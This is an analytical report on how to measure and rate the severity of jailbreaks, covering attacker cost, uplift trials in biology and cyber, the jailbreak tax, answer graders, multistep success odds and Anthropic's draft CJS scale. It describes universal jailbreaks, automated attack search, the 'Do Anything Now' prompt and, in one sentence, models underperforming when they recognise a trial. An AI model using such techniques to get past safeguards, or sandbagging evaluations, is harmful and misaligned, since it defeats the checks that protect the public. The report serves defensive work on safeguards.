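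More capable models were only slightly harder to break in a contest that AISI ran with the testing company Gray Swan. A newer model may also resist jailbreaks better in one field but not in others. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four fields.

Attackers improve as well. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team built more sophisticated attacks, and he thought the field was a long way from solving the problem. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It is the adaptive kind of attack that FAR.AI left out. The hours needed to break a model can therefore fall again even if the model doesn't change, so a developer has to repeat its tests with new attacks.

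### The newest models

Gray Swan tests new models with attacks that it collects in public contests and publishes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, an attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon. In a contest that month with 24 models, the chance ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

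If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 6 attempts on the weakest model in the contest, and after about 230 on the strongest. Real attempts aren't independent, because a good attacker learns from failures and a developer may ban an account that keeps setting off its classifiers. One success may yield only a single harmful answer, which is much less than a universal jailbreak would give.

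Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, wrote on 18 November that investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could bypass the safeguards of four major AI platforms. The investigators obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and for building an explosive. This confirms that jailbreaks remained a problem for widely used products in late 2026. But "bypassed" could mean that a platform's safeguards held for five minutes or for five weeks, and those would call for very different responses.

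### Why attacker cost tells more than a pass or fail

Davies's team has broken every model it has tested, so they would all fail a pass-or-fail test. Measuring the time and money each attack takes distinguishes the model that took ten minutes to break from the one that took seven hours. A defender can also compare the cost in dollars with what likely attackers can afford. Almost anyone could spend $58 on a whim. A bill of $14,000 would put off most individuals, but probably not a criminal gang that expected to steal millions, and certainly not a government.

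FAR.AI breaks the cost down roughly as follows:

cost ≈ price per attempt × techniques tried before one works × attempts per technique

Suppose that an attempt costs 5 cents, that one technique in 50 is universal, and that the attacker tests each technique with 20 attempts. Finding a universal technique then costs about $50. If the developer improves its safeguards until only one technique in 5,000 is universal, the cost rises to about $5,000. A pass-or-fail test would not show this improvement, because the model would fail both before and after it.

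The dollar figures depend on assumptions about the attacker. FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent by the number of jailbreaks it found. It also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants just one jailbreak and makes sure it is reliable. In a typical field, this came to $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini if the attacker gave each technique a quick trial first, and to $925 and $3,300 if the attacker tested every technique in full. The models ranked in the same order under every set of assumptions FAR.AI tried. FAR.AI assumed throughout that the attacker already has its toolkit, so the estimates are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. They also cover only the first discovery of a jailbreak, and someone who copies a published one may pay nothing.

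Even with this uncertainty, the differences are large, both between models and within them. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, including the Google and SpaceXAI models, whose safeguards failed in every other field. This suggests that the two companies could have protected those other fields better. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness that FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. The strongest safeguards came from more than a year of work on layered defences, which other developers can now partly copy.

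The gap between companies also affects people who never use the weaker models, because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok instead. Anthropic's investment in safeguards therefore protects the public less while a comparable model is cheap to break. Developers can't make jailbreaks impossible, but a company that neglects its safeguards for that reason gives up substantial protection, since FAR.AI's figures suggest that some developers have made jailbreaks more than a hundred times as expensive to find as others have.

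## How much does a jailbreak add to what an attacker could already do?

Capability gain, the first of the four factors in a jailbreak's severity, compares what an attacker could do with and without the jailbreak:

capability gain = harm achievable with the jailbroken model − harm achievable with the best available alternative

Suppose a gang could steal $2 million with the tools it already has, and $2.5 million with a jailbroken model. The capability gain is $500,000. If the gang could also steal $2.5 million with a rival model, the gain is zero.

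A jailbreak adds some amount of harm, and expressing that amount as a percentage increase can obscure its size. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks, which is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The baseline is the harm an attacker could do without the jailbreak. It changes as new tools appear, so a jailbreak's capability gain can change even if the model stays the same.

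### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a vast number of programs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In its draft severity scheme, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the flaw on different dates.

The draft rates a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell differently depending on the date, even though the model's behaviour is the same. The draft assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021. The jailbreak would then have given an attacker a way into systems that nobody yet knew to defend, so the draft rates it as serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so an attacker gains nothing from a model that points it out, and the draft gives the jailbreak its lowest rating.

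The zero applies to a jailbreak that can yield nothing better than Log4Shell. Testers may well try a technique on a known flaw because they can check the answer. If the same technique would also get the model to find unknown flaws, its capability gain is large, even if the demonstration found only a known one. An assessor therefore has to ask what else the technique could produce, and whether other models could produce it too, which was one of the issues in the Fable 5 dispute.

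The quality of the output also matters. If a jailbroken model lists 100 suspected flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs an expert to pick out the three. Anthropic rates the capability gain lower in such cases, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

### Trials with and without the model

The most direct way to measure capability gain is to give some people the model, withhold it from others, and compare what they achieve. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025. The models ran without safety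 classifiers, so this access was fairly close to what a jailbreak would offer.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have lowered people's chances of success somewhat, or may have more than doubled them. People with models did get further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. But the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

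Models helped far more with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult written and computing tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so more practised users might gain more. Comparing the two trials suggests that models can supply knowledge much more easily than practical skill, and that high scores on written tests overstate what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

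In cybersecurity, the model can do the work itself. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run for AISI at the research institute RAND. In the trial, 157 people, half of them with AI, were given three chains of attack to carry out on practice systems. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills, though most of the trial's differences were not statistically significant. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of those who did had to follow up three or more times. AI might have helped them more if a jailbreak had removed the refusals.

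This result was out of date within weeks of publication. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude models from early 2026, set up as agents that could run commands themselves. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking.

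The practice systems had no defenders, so the agents' success doesn't show that they could break into a well-run company. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), an agent using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash worked alone on a different test network and failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. The two results are compatible because both the model and the target differed.

Trials take months, and models improve in the meantime. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months. The RAND trial used models from August 2025 and came out nine months later. At AISI's rate, the length of those cyber tasks would have nearly quadrupled by then.

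### Expert grading and small trials

Asking volunteers to make a dangerous virus would be unsafe, so experts can grade their written plans instead. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a trial for Beam, a model that anyone can download. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to rebuild the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. Ten used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival downloadable model. An expert scored each plan against 14 weighted criteria.

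The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Most people in both groups scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices make biological weapons.

The trial is weak evidence for that. It had no group without AI, so it couldn't measure how much either model helped beyond a search engine. It also had only ten people per model. If a model substantially helped one novice in 50, a group of ten would include no such novice about four times in five. A defender should worry more about the person who scored 56 than about the typical participant, because one capable attacker may be enough.

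Small trials are especially misleading when a company treats "no significant gain" as reassuring. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), developers' safety policies generally require a gain to be "material", meaning statistically significant and large enough to matter. A trial with 20 people will rarely find a significant gain unless the gain is very large. Another problem, raised in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), is that a model may underperform if it recognises that it is in a trial.

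### Why a harmful-looking answer may be useless

A jailbreak can get a model to answer and still make the answer worse, for example because the model has to follow a complicated prompt while it works on the question. Nikolić and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, call the lost accuracy a jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when a jailbreak is used to get past its safeguards. It compares the model's accuracy without safeguards to its accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the attempts in which the jailbreak got an answer. If the model was right 80% of the time without safeguards and 60% of the time when jailbroken, the tax is 25%. To measure it, researchers trained models to refuse questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, and then jailbroke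 them.

The tax is much smaller for stronger models. Across 28 jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues found an average tax of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, compared with 7.7% for Opus 4.6. The best automated attack on Opus 4.6 had a tax of only about 2%. The tax was higher on questions that needed more reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent on a longer task. The main figures may be too low for a real attacker, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and used an answer key, which an attacker wouldn't have, to keep the one with the most correct answers.

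A jailbreak tax removes the capability gain only if it lowers the model to the level of the best alternative. Suppose a leading model scores 80 on some test and the best freely available model scores 65. After a tax of 7.7%, the leading model scores about 74 and is still nine points ahead. After a tax of 33.1%, it scores about 54, and the attacker would do better with the free model.

Checking real harmful answers is harder, because there is often no agreed correct answer to compare them with. Many automatic graders check for an opening such as "Sure, here is", or use another model's overall verdict. Suppose someone asks for a bread recipe and gets the reply "Sure, here is how to bake bread: mix the right ingredients in the right proportions." A crude grader may count this as an answer, although it is too vague to bake from.

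Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, deal with this by splitting a question into up to five parts. Their grader gives each part a weight, removes irrelevant sentences from the reply, and scores how well the rest answers each part, from 0 to 1. For the bread recipe, the ingredients might have a weight of 0.5, the quantities 0.3 and the baking time 0.2. A reply that listed every ingredient, was vague about quantities and left out the baking time might get

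0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.575

This counts as a partial success, because a full success needs a score of at least 0.75. JADES and human graders agreed on whether a jailbreak had at least partly succeeded for 98.5% of 400 replies. Scoring with JADES lowered the measured success rate of one attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 93% to 69%, and for every attack tested, at most a quarter of the successes were full ones. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model would give better answers.

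In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also remove the irrelevant material, then check whether the rest is a complete answer. Their grader matched human labels on 97.27% of 330 replies, none of which were outright refusals. They also criticise the jailbreak tax experiments because mathematics and biology questions may not resemble real malicious requests. Their standard can still pass a reply that is complete and clear but wrong. For such replies, Chu and colleagues offer an optional fact-checking step, which was 97% accurate on a separate set of questions with reference answers.

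These graders measure only how useful an answer is, so an assessor still has to compare it with what the attacker could get elsewhere.

### Help for novices and help for experts

The cyber evidence on whether novices or experts gain more is mixed. In the RAND trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical users, mostly on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave novices basic skills and the motivation to keep going. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams benefited most in a hacking competition with 1,078 teams. Hack The Box analysed its own data, and the competition wasn't a randomised trial, so the teams that used AI may have differed in other ways. The RAND participants also used chatbots, while the competition teams used agents.

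In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that people working alone gain information but still lack the expertise and practical means to use it. Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment. States may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but a modest improvement in a state's capabilities could matter more.

Which group matters more depends on how many people are in it and how much each one's chance of success rises:

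extra attacks = number of attackers × rise in each one's chance of success

Suppose a jailbreak raises the chance of success from zero to one in a million for each of 10,000 novices, and from 1% to 2% for each of 20 experts. The expected number of extra successful attacks is 0.01 from the novices and 0.2 from the experts. If the jailbreak instead raised each novice's chance to one in 10,000, the expected number from the novices would be 1, five times the number from the experts. A single average across all users would hide which group adds more attacks, so trials should report the gain for each group separately.

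Agents make the distinction less clear. When a model only gives advice, the user needs enough skill to act on it. But the agents that solved RAND's challenges did nearly all the work, so they gave beginners abilities that technically skilled people had lacked a few months earlier.

### When every developer measures against its rivals

Developers also use capability gain to decide how strong their safeguards need to be. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that attackers would use the rival's model anyway, so stricter safeguards would prevent little harm.

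The trouble is that small increases add up. Suppose that each new model adds 5% to the harm achievable with the best model before it, and that every developer considers 5% acceptable. After n releases, the harm achievable is

(1 + 0.05)^n

times its original level. After 15 releases it has more than doubled, although no developer has ever exceeded its limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Only a post-AI baseline rises with each release. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), inconsistent baselines are still a problem across the industry.

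The choice of baseline changes how dangerous Beam looks. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, against a reference score of 31% for expert biologists. That was the highest score of 13 downloadable models, by less than one percentage point. Reflection AI compared Beam with other downloadable models and judged that it did not materially add to the risk of biological weapons. The test result looks much more worrying when compared with a world without such models, although the laboratory trial is a reason not to treat it as a measure of real danger. Once Beam is public, it becomes part of the baseline for the next model.

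Measuring against rivals can also weaken safeguards, because if one company lowers its standards, others may follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. OpenAI tried to prevent this with a policy that required it to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and to announce any reduction.

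Even a single company's decision may be wrong, because a rival with weaker safeguards makes the company's own safeguard pointless only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The last condition is unlikely to hold if the models have different strengths. The company also has to judge how good the rival's safeguards are, and much of the information it needs is secret.

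### When blocking stops nobody

A good reply to the rising-baseline objection is that blocking a freely available capability in one more model hardly affects attackers, who can use another model, but does affect defenders who rely on that one. Anthropic applies this argument to finding software flaws. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't, but considers it beneficial for the model to find and help fix flaws that many others can find.

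The reply is strongest when the alternative is a downloadable model. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the right comparison is with that model after someone has removed its refusals. A company that runs its own model can repair weak safeguards, and FAR.AI's results suggest that some companies could do so fairly easily. If other developers use those weak safeguards as the baseline, they are treating a fixable problem as permanent.

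Downloadable models also improve, so jailbreaking a leading model adds capability only until they catch up. If they were six months behind and AISI's doubling time held for both, the leading model could handle cyber tasks about 2.4 times as long as those they could handle. With a one-month lag, the tasks would be only about 16% longer. Blocking jailbreaks of the leading model therefore mostly delays attackers, and the value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. In cybersecurity, they can use the same models to find and repair flaws before attackers get equal tools. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that protects millions of people within days, so the argument for giving defenders the same help is weaker there.

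The objection and the reply apply to different decisions. A team choosing which jailbreak to fix this week should use today's baseline, because closing a route that attackers can easily replace prevents little harm. A government deciding whether the total risk is acceptable needs a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the tools of 2023. A developer that reported only the comparison with today's baseline could truthfully describe every release as a small step while the total risk kept growing.

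## How widely does a jailbreak work, and how easily can it be used?

A jailbreak that greatly improves an attacker's abilities on one task may still be of little use, because attackers need help with several tasks to carry out most serious attacks. An attacker may also lack the skill to use the jailbreak or be unable to obtain it. The other three factors in Anthropic's draft scheme cover these limits: breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

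### Three meanings of breadth

Breadth usually means the number of distinct harmful tasks on which a technique works. Anthropic's draft counts targets, tasks and types of attack, and gives a technique zero for breadth if it works on only one software flaw. Anthropic and FAR.AI both call a jailbreak universal if it works across most of a single field, so even a universal jailbreak may be limited to one field. The universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found by random search tended to work in only one of their five fields. Their expert found many more that worked in three or more fields.

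People also call a jailbreak broad if it works on many models. Mozilla's 0DIN project, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, calls this the "blast radius" in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, which counts affected companies and models separately. In the framework's worked example, a technique affects three of five companies (60%) and seven of ten models (70%). The number of companies matters because each has to fix its own safeguards, and attackers can move to whichever company is slowest to fix theirs.

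The number of models a jailbreak works on is less informative about harm, since an attacker needs only one, and a single leading model may be more useful than ten weak ones. 0DIN also requires a technique to work on at least one model outside Grok, Mistral and Command R, because it found that those three already broke content rules too readily.

0DIN also measures the range of tasks, which it calls "retargetability". This is the share of test subjects to which a researcher can redirect the technique, such as two out of three. 0DIN's standard subjects include nerve agents, anthrax, and the text of the first *Harry Potter* book. A technique that works on methamphetamine and *Harry Potter* therefore has the same retargetability as one that works on nerve agents and anthrax, although the second is far more dangerous. A count of subjects is useful only alongside a measure of the harm each could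 do.

The third meaning is about the product the model runs in, including how many people use it and which other systems it can control. If one user in a million wants to cause serious harm, a chatbot with 100 million users would have about 100 such users, while a company's internal assistant with 500 users would probably have none. But the internal assistant may be able to change the company's databases, so a single malicious user could do more damage there.

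### Why harms with many steps need breadth

Making a weapon or breaking into a well-defended network takes many steps, and failing at one of them can stop the whole attack. If the attacker has the same chance of success p at each of n steps, and the steps are independent, then

chance of completing the attack = p^n

An attacker who must complete eight steps succeeds 43% of the time with a 90% chance at each step, but only 0.4% of the time with a 50% chance at each. A technique that works on half the tasks is therefore much less than half as useful as one that works on all of them.

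Attackers can improve their chances by trying each step several times. With k tries per step, the formula becomes

chance of completing the attack = (1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

| Chance of success per try | Eight steps, one try each | Eight steps, up to five tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | Over 99.9% |
| 75% | 10% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 78% |
| 10% | 0.000001% | 0.08% |

The last column applies only if the attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one. An attacker who collects five answers for each of eight steps but can't judge them has 390,625 possible combinations (5^8). If half the answers are good, about one combination in 256 will work, so picking one at random gives the same 0.4% chance as before.

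A jailbreak's reliability therefore matters most to novices. Improving it from 50% to 90% per try multiplies the chance of success by about 110 for someone who can't check the answers. For an expert who can check them and try five times, the chance rises from 78% to nearly 100%. Anthropic gives a similar reason for concentrating on universal jailbreaks, arguing that non-experts usually can't verify scientific claims and so need accurate, detailed answers for nearly every step.

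Checking a model's answers is easier in some fields than in others. A hacker can run a piece of code and often knows within seconds whether it works. Someone following a laboratory procedure may wait days for a result and, if the procedure fails, may not know which step went wrong.

The 75% row shows how much depends on the definition of "universal". An attacker whose jailbreak only just met FAR.AI's 75% threshold would complete an eight-step plan 10% of the time with one try per step. With five tries per step and a way to check the answers, the same attacker would almost always complete the plan.

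All these figures assume that steps and retries succeed or fail independently, which is rarely true. If a wording gets past the safeguards either at every step or at none, a 50% chance per step means a 50% chance overall, not 0.4%. Retries may also help less than the table suggests, because a model that gets a step wrong may repeat the same mistake five times. The true figure depends on how strongly the outcomes are correlated, and assessors seldom have the data to measure this.

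### What a leaky safeguard still prevents

Anthropic used a similar calculation to estimate how much its prototype classifiers would hinder an attacker. It assumed a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with half the detail. Based on its most successful tester, it assumed that an attacker would get full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The average chance per step is then

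0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

The drop from 95% to 77% compounds over many steps. For a process with 50 steps, Anthropic estimated that the classifiers would make success about 100,000 times less likely. The benefit is much smaller for a process with eight steps, where the classifiers would reduce the chance of success from 66% to 12%, or about fivefold, under the same assumptions.

Anthropic presents this as an illustration and lists several weaknesses. The steps of a real attack depend on one another and differ in difficulty, and an attacker can often recover from a mistake by asking another question. In the prototype's test, only four reports answered the most resistant of the ten questions in at least half the detail, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. If an attack depends on the most resistant question, an average over all ten makes the jailbreak look more useful than it is.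 Anthropic recommends testing the questions a real attacker would need answered.

Attackers can also combine narrow jailbreaks. If one technique works on the first four steps of a plan and another works on the last four, together they cover all eight. In Anthropic's test, combining techniques helped only slightly. No single report contained fully detailed answers to more than five of the ten questions, and no participant's combined reports answered more than six in full detail. Anthropic's draft still lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating if it makes other unfixed jailbreaks materially more dangerous.

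Defenders can also benefit when an attack depends on many steps. If an attack has eight steps, each with a 90% chance of success, cutting just one to 10% lowers the chance of completing the attack from 43% to about 5%. This works only if the attacker can't get that step done another way, such as with another company's model. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes examining cyberattacks from end to end for this kind of reason. Looking at every phase can help AI developers decide where to aim their defences.

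### How much effort a known technique takes

Ease of weaponisation is how much work remains once an attacker knows the technique. Anthropic scores a jailbreak high if it works with a single prompt, or on the first or second try, and low if it needs skilled prompting and many retries.

Using a difficult jailbreak takes skill with language models, and people who have that skill may know nothing about the harmful field. A trained chemist who has hardly used a chatbot couldn't use a technique that needs delicate prompting. A hobbyist who jailbreaks models for fun but never studied chemistry could use it, but couldn't tell whether the answers were right. If someone turns the technique into a single prompt that anyone can paste, the chemist becomes much more dangerous and the hobbyist gains little.

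Groups can combine both skills. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. The difficulty of weaponising a jailbreak is therefore less of an obstacle to an organised group than to a person working alone.

### How easily an attacker can find the technique

Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get the technique in the first place. Anthropic's draft gives the top score to a technique that is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted researcher has reported it and is keeping it confidential.

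The rule on confidential reports is questionable because one researcher's silence doesn't stop others from finding the same technique. They will probably need about as long as the researcher did, so an attacker may already have a technique that took only an afternoon to find. An assessor should consider how hard the technique was to find as well as who knows about it.

FAR.AI's results show how easy an unpublished jailbreak can be to find. Random combinations worked against Grok 4.5 often enough that an attacker with the same components wouldn't need to know in advance which combination to use. Across the two models that broke, the expert and random search did best in nearly the same fields, with a correlation of 0.93. For these models, an unskilled attacker with a good program could probably find the same weaknesses as the expert, but more slowly.

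Whether a jailbreak stays secret also depends on what researchers do with their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a researcher with no good way to report a jailbreak may publish it or sell it on the black market. But confidentiality agreements may prevent a researcher from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness.

### When someone publishes or automates a technique

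A jailbreak's rating can change quickly even if the model stays the same, because someone may publish the technique, making it easier to obtain, or automate it, making it easier to use.

| Event | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher publishes a technique that needs skilled prompting | No change | Rises |
| An attacker writes a private program that carries it out | Rises for that attacker | No change |
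| The attacker shares the program | Rises for everyone | Rises |
| The developer blocks the published wording | Falls, since attackers must adapt it | No change in the underlying idea |

Blocking the published wording of a jailbreak may not help for long. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work badly because companies block prompts that circulate widely, so they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. Their components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so a company that blocks only the combinations it has seen will leave many others open.

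Automation matters most for techniques that need many retries. Gray Swan measured a 1.4% success rate for chemical weapons requests to GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average if attempts were independent, which would take about six hours by hand at five minutes each. A program could make the attempts much faster, but it would have to recognise a useful answer.

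Defenders use automation too. 0DIN packages jailbreaks disclosed through its reward programme as ready-made tests for security tools from NVIDIA and Microsoft, and its own scanner runs more than 450 such tests. A developer can run them after every update to check that old weaknesses haven't come back. An attacker with a similar collection could try hundreds of techniques without understanding any of them, so developers should assume that someone will try the published jailbreaks they haven't tested for.

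### A secret universal jailbreak or a public narrow one?

Suppose a developer learns of two jailbreaks. One is universal, but only the trusted researcher who reported it knows how it works. The other unlocks a single harmful task, and thousands of people have seen it online. The first scores high on breadth and low on discoverability, and the second scores the reverse.

The factors alone don't settle which is worse, but an estimate of expected harm can. Suppose that the public jailbreak will cause $200,000 of harm over the next month if nobody fixes it. The universal one would cause $50 million if attackers got hold of it. The two are equally urgent if the chance of that happening within the month is

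$200,000 ÷ $50 million = 0.4%

If the researcher found the universal jailbreak after a few days with public tools, the chance of someone else finding it is probably well above 0.4%, and the developer should fix it first. If finding it took a specialist team a year, the public jailbreak may be more urgent.

The estimate also holds only while the universal jailbreak stays secret. If it leaked, it would immediately become the more urgent of the two, and the developer would need a fix within hours. It therefore makes sense to start working on a fix before then, even if the public jailbreak gets fixed first.

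### The same technique in two products

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that has autonomous access to a company's live systems. The same jailbreak would create very different risks in the two, so an assessor would need to know things that Anthropic's four factors leave out: which systems and data the model can reach, what it can do without approval, and what would follow if it were misused.

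Suppose an airline's chatbot can only look up flight times, while its maintenance agent can change databases and restart servers. A junior employee is allowed to use the agent to read reports. If the employee jailbreaks the chatbot, it may write something embarrassing. If the same technique works on the agent, the employee may be able to delete the airline's bookings. If the embarrassing text would cost the airline $1,000 and the deleted bookings would cost $10 million, a 10% chance of success makes the expected harm $100 for the chatbot and $1 million for the agent.

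The airline can reduce the second figure without fixing the jailbreak. It could give the agent only the permissions of the person using it, or require a manager to approve any deletion. The model's developer can rate the technique, but it can't set these limits for the airline and often won't know what the agent is connected to, so the airline has to work out how severe the jailbreak is in its own systems.

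Some harms depend much less on what the model is connected to. If the airline built its chatbot on a leading model, a jailbreak might get the chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the explanation would be just as dangerous as one from the developer's own website. An assessor should therefore consider what the model can tell people separately from what it can do itself.

Agents can also make attacks with many steps more likely to succeed. A person using a chatbot has to carry out each step, judge whether it worked and ask again if it didn't. An agent with the right tools can do all of this itself, at least in cybersecurity, where it can run its code and see the result. In the eight-step example, this could raise a novice's chance of success from 0.4% to as much as 78%, with the same jailbreak and the same 50% success rate per try. Anthropic tested its prototype classifiers only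 on preset questions to a chatbot, and it acknowledges that they might perform differently in other settings.

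## How are these factors combined into a severity rating?

A team can't always decide which of two jailbreaks to fix first from four separate scores, because one jailbreak may score high where the other scores low. Estimates of expected harm in dollars would let the team rank them, but assessors rarely have the figures. Several groups have therefore proposed formulas that combine the scores into a single rating.

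### The CJS draft, step by step

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). An assessor determines the level in four steps.

1. Score the capability gain from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.
2. Score its breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.
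3. Add the four scores and convert the sum into a provisional level.
4. Decide whether the jailbreak deserves a higher level. The assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples, one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a harmless example of SQL injection, an old database attack that common tutorials explain, gets CJS-0. Mitchell also reports that saving an attacker a material amount of time, money or expertise counts as a capability gain, even if the attacker could have done the same more slowly without the model.

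Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each several times more serious than the last, but it doesn't specify the multiple. If it were five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1 (5 × 5 × 5). Adding or averaging levels is therefore misleading. A team that closed 20 CJS-1 jailbreaks in a month might have prevented less harm than one that closed a single CJS-4.

The scale also covers only cyberattacks, while some jailbreaks work in several fields. CNAS (2026), a think tank, gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a piece of text that early ChatGPT users could add to almost any forbidden request to get an answer. CJS would rate how much such a jailbreak helped hackers but not how much it helped someone asking about chemical weapons. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic pays researchers for jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers on a sliding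 scale. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are, which Anthropic judges by an internal rubric at its sole discretion. This may be a reasonable way to set payments, but it doesn't give other companies or governments a severity level they can compare with their own.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks that Ferreira compares to CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. One change from Anthropic's own draft is the group backing the scale, since the Forum's members include OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its partners on that draft.

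Its three criteria (capability gain, scope and ease of deployment) correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's factors, but Ferreira's list does not include discoverability. If the Forum treats discoverability as part of ease of deployment, the two systems may differ little. Otherwise, a jailbreak would keep the same rating after someone posted it online, even though far more people could then use it.

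Discoverability could arguably be left out of the rating, because it is the factor that can change fastest and an assessor can only guess who else has found a technique. The rating would stay valid for longer, and the developer could track separately whether the technique had spread. But the developer would then need a second rule for how much faster to act when it had.

### When adding gives the wrong order

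Adding scores may seem an odd way to measure risk, because the quantities behind them multiply:

expected harm = people who have the technique × share who could and would use it × extra harm each would do

If 10,000 people have a technique, 1% of them use it, and each does $5,000 of extra harm, the total is $500,000. Doubling any one of the three numbers doubles the total.

Adding the scores can still rank jailbreaks correctly if each point multiplies the risk by the same amount. For example, if an extra point on any factor doubles the risk, two extra points quadruple it, whichever factors they are on, so the jailbreak with the higher sum always has the higher risk. Anthropic describes its scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which fits this reading.

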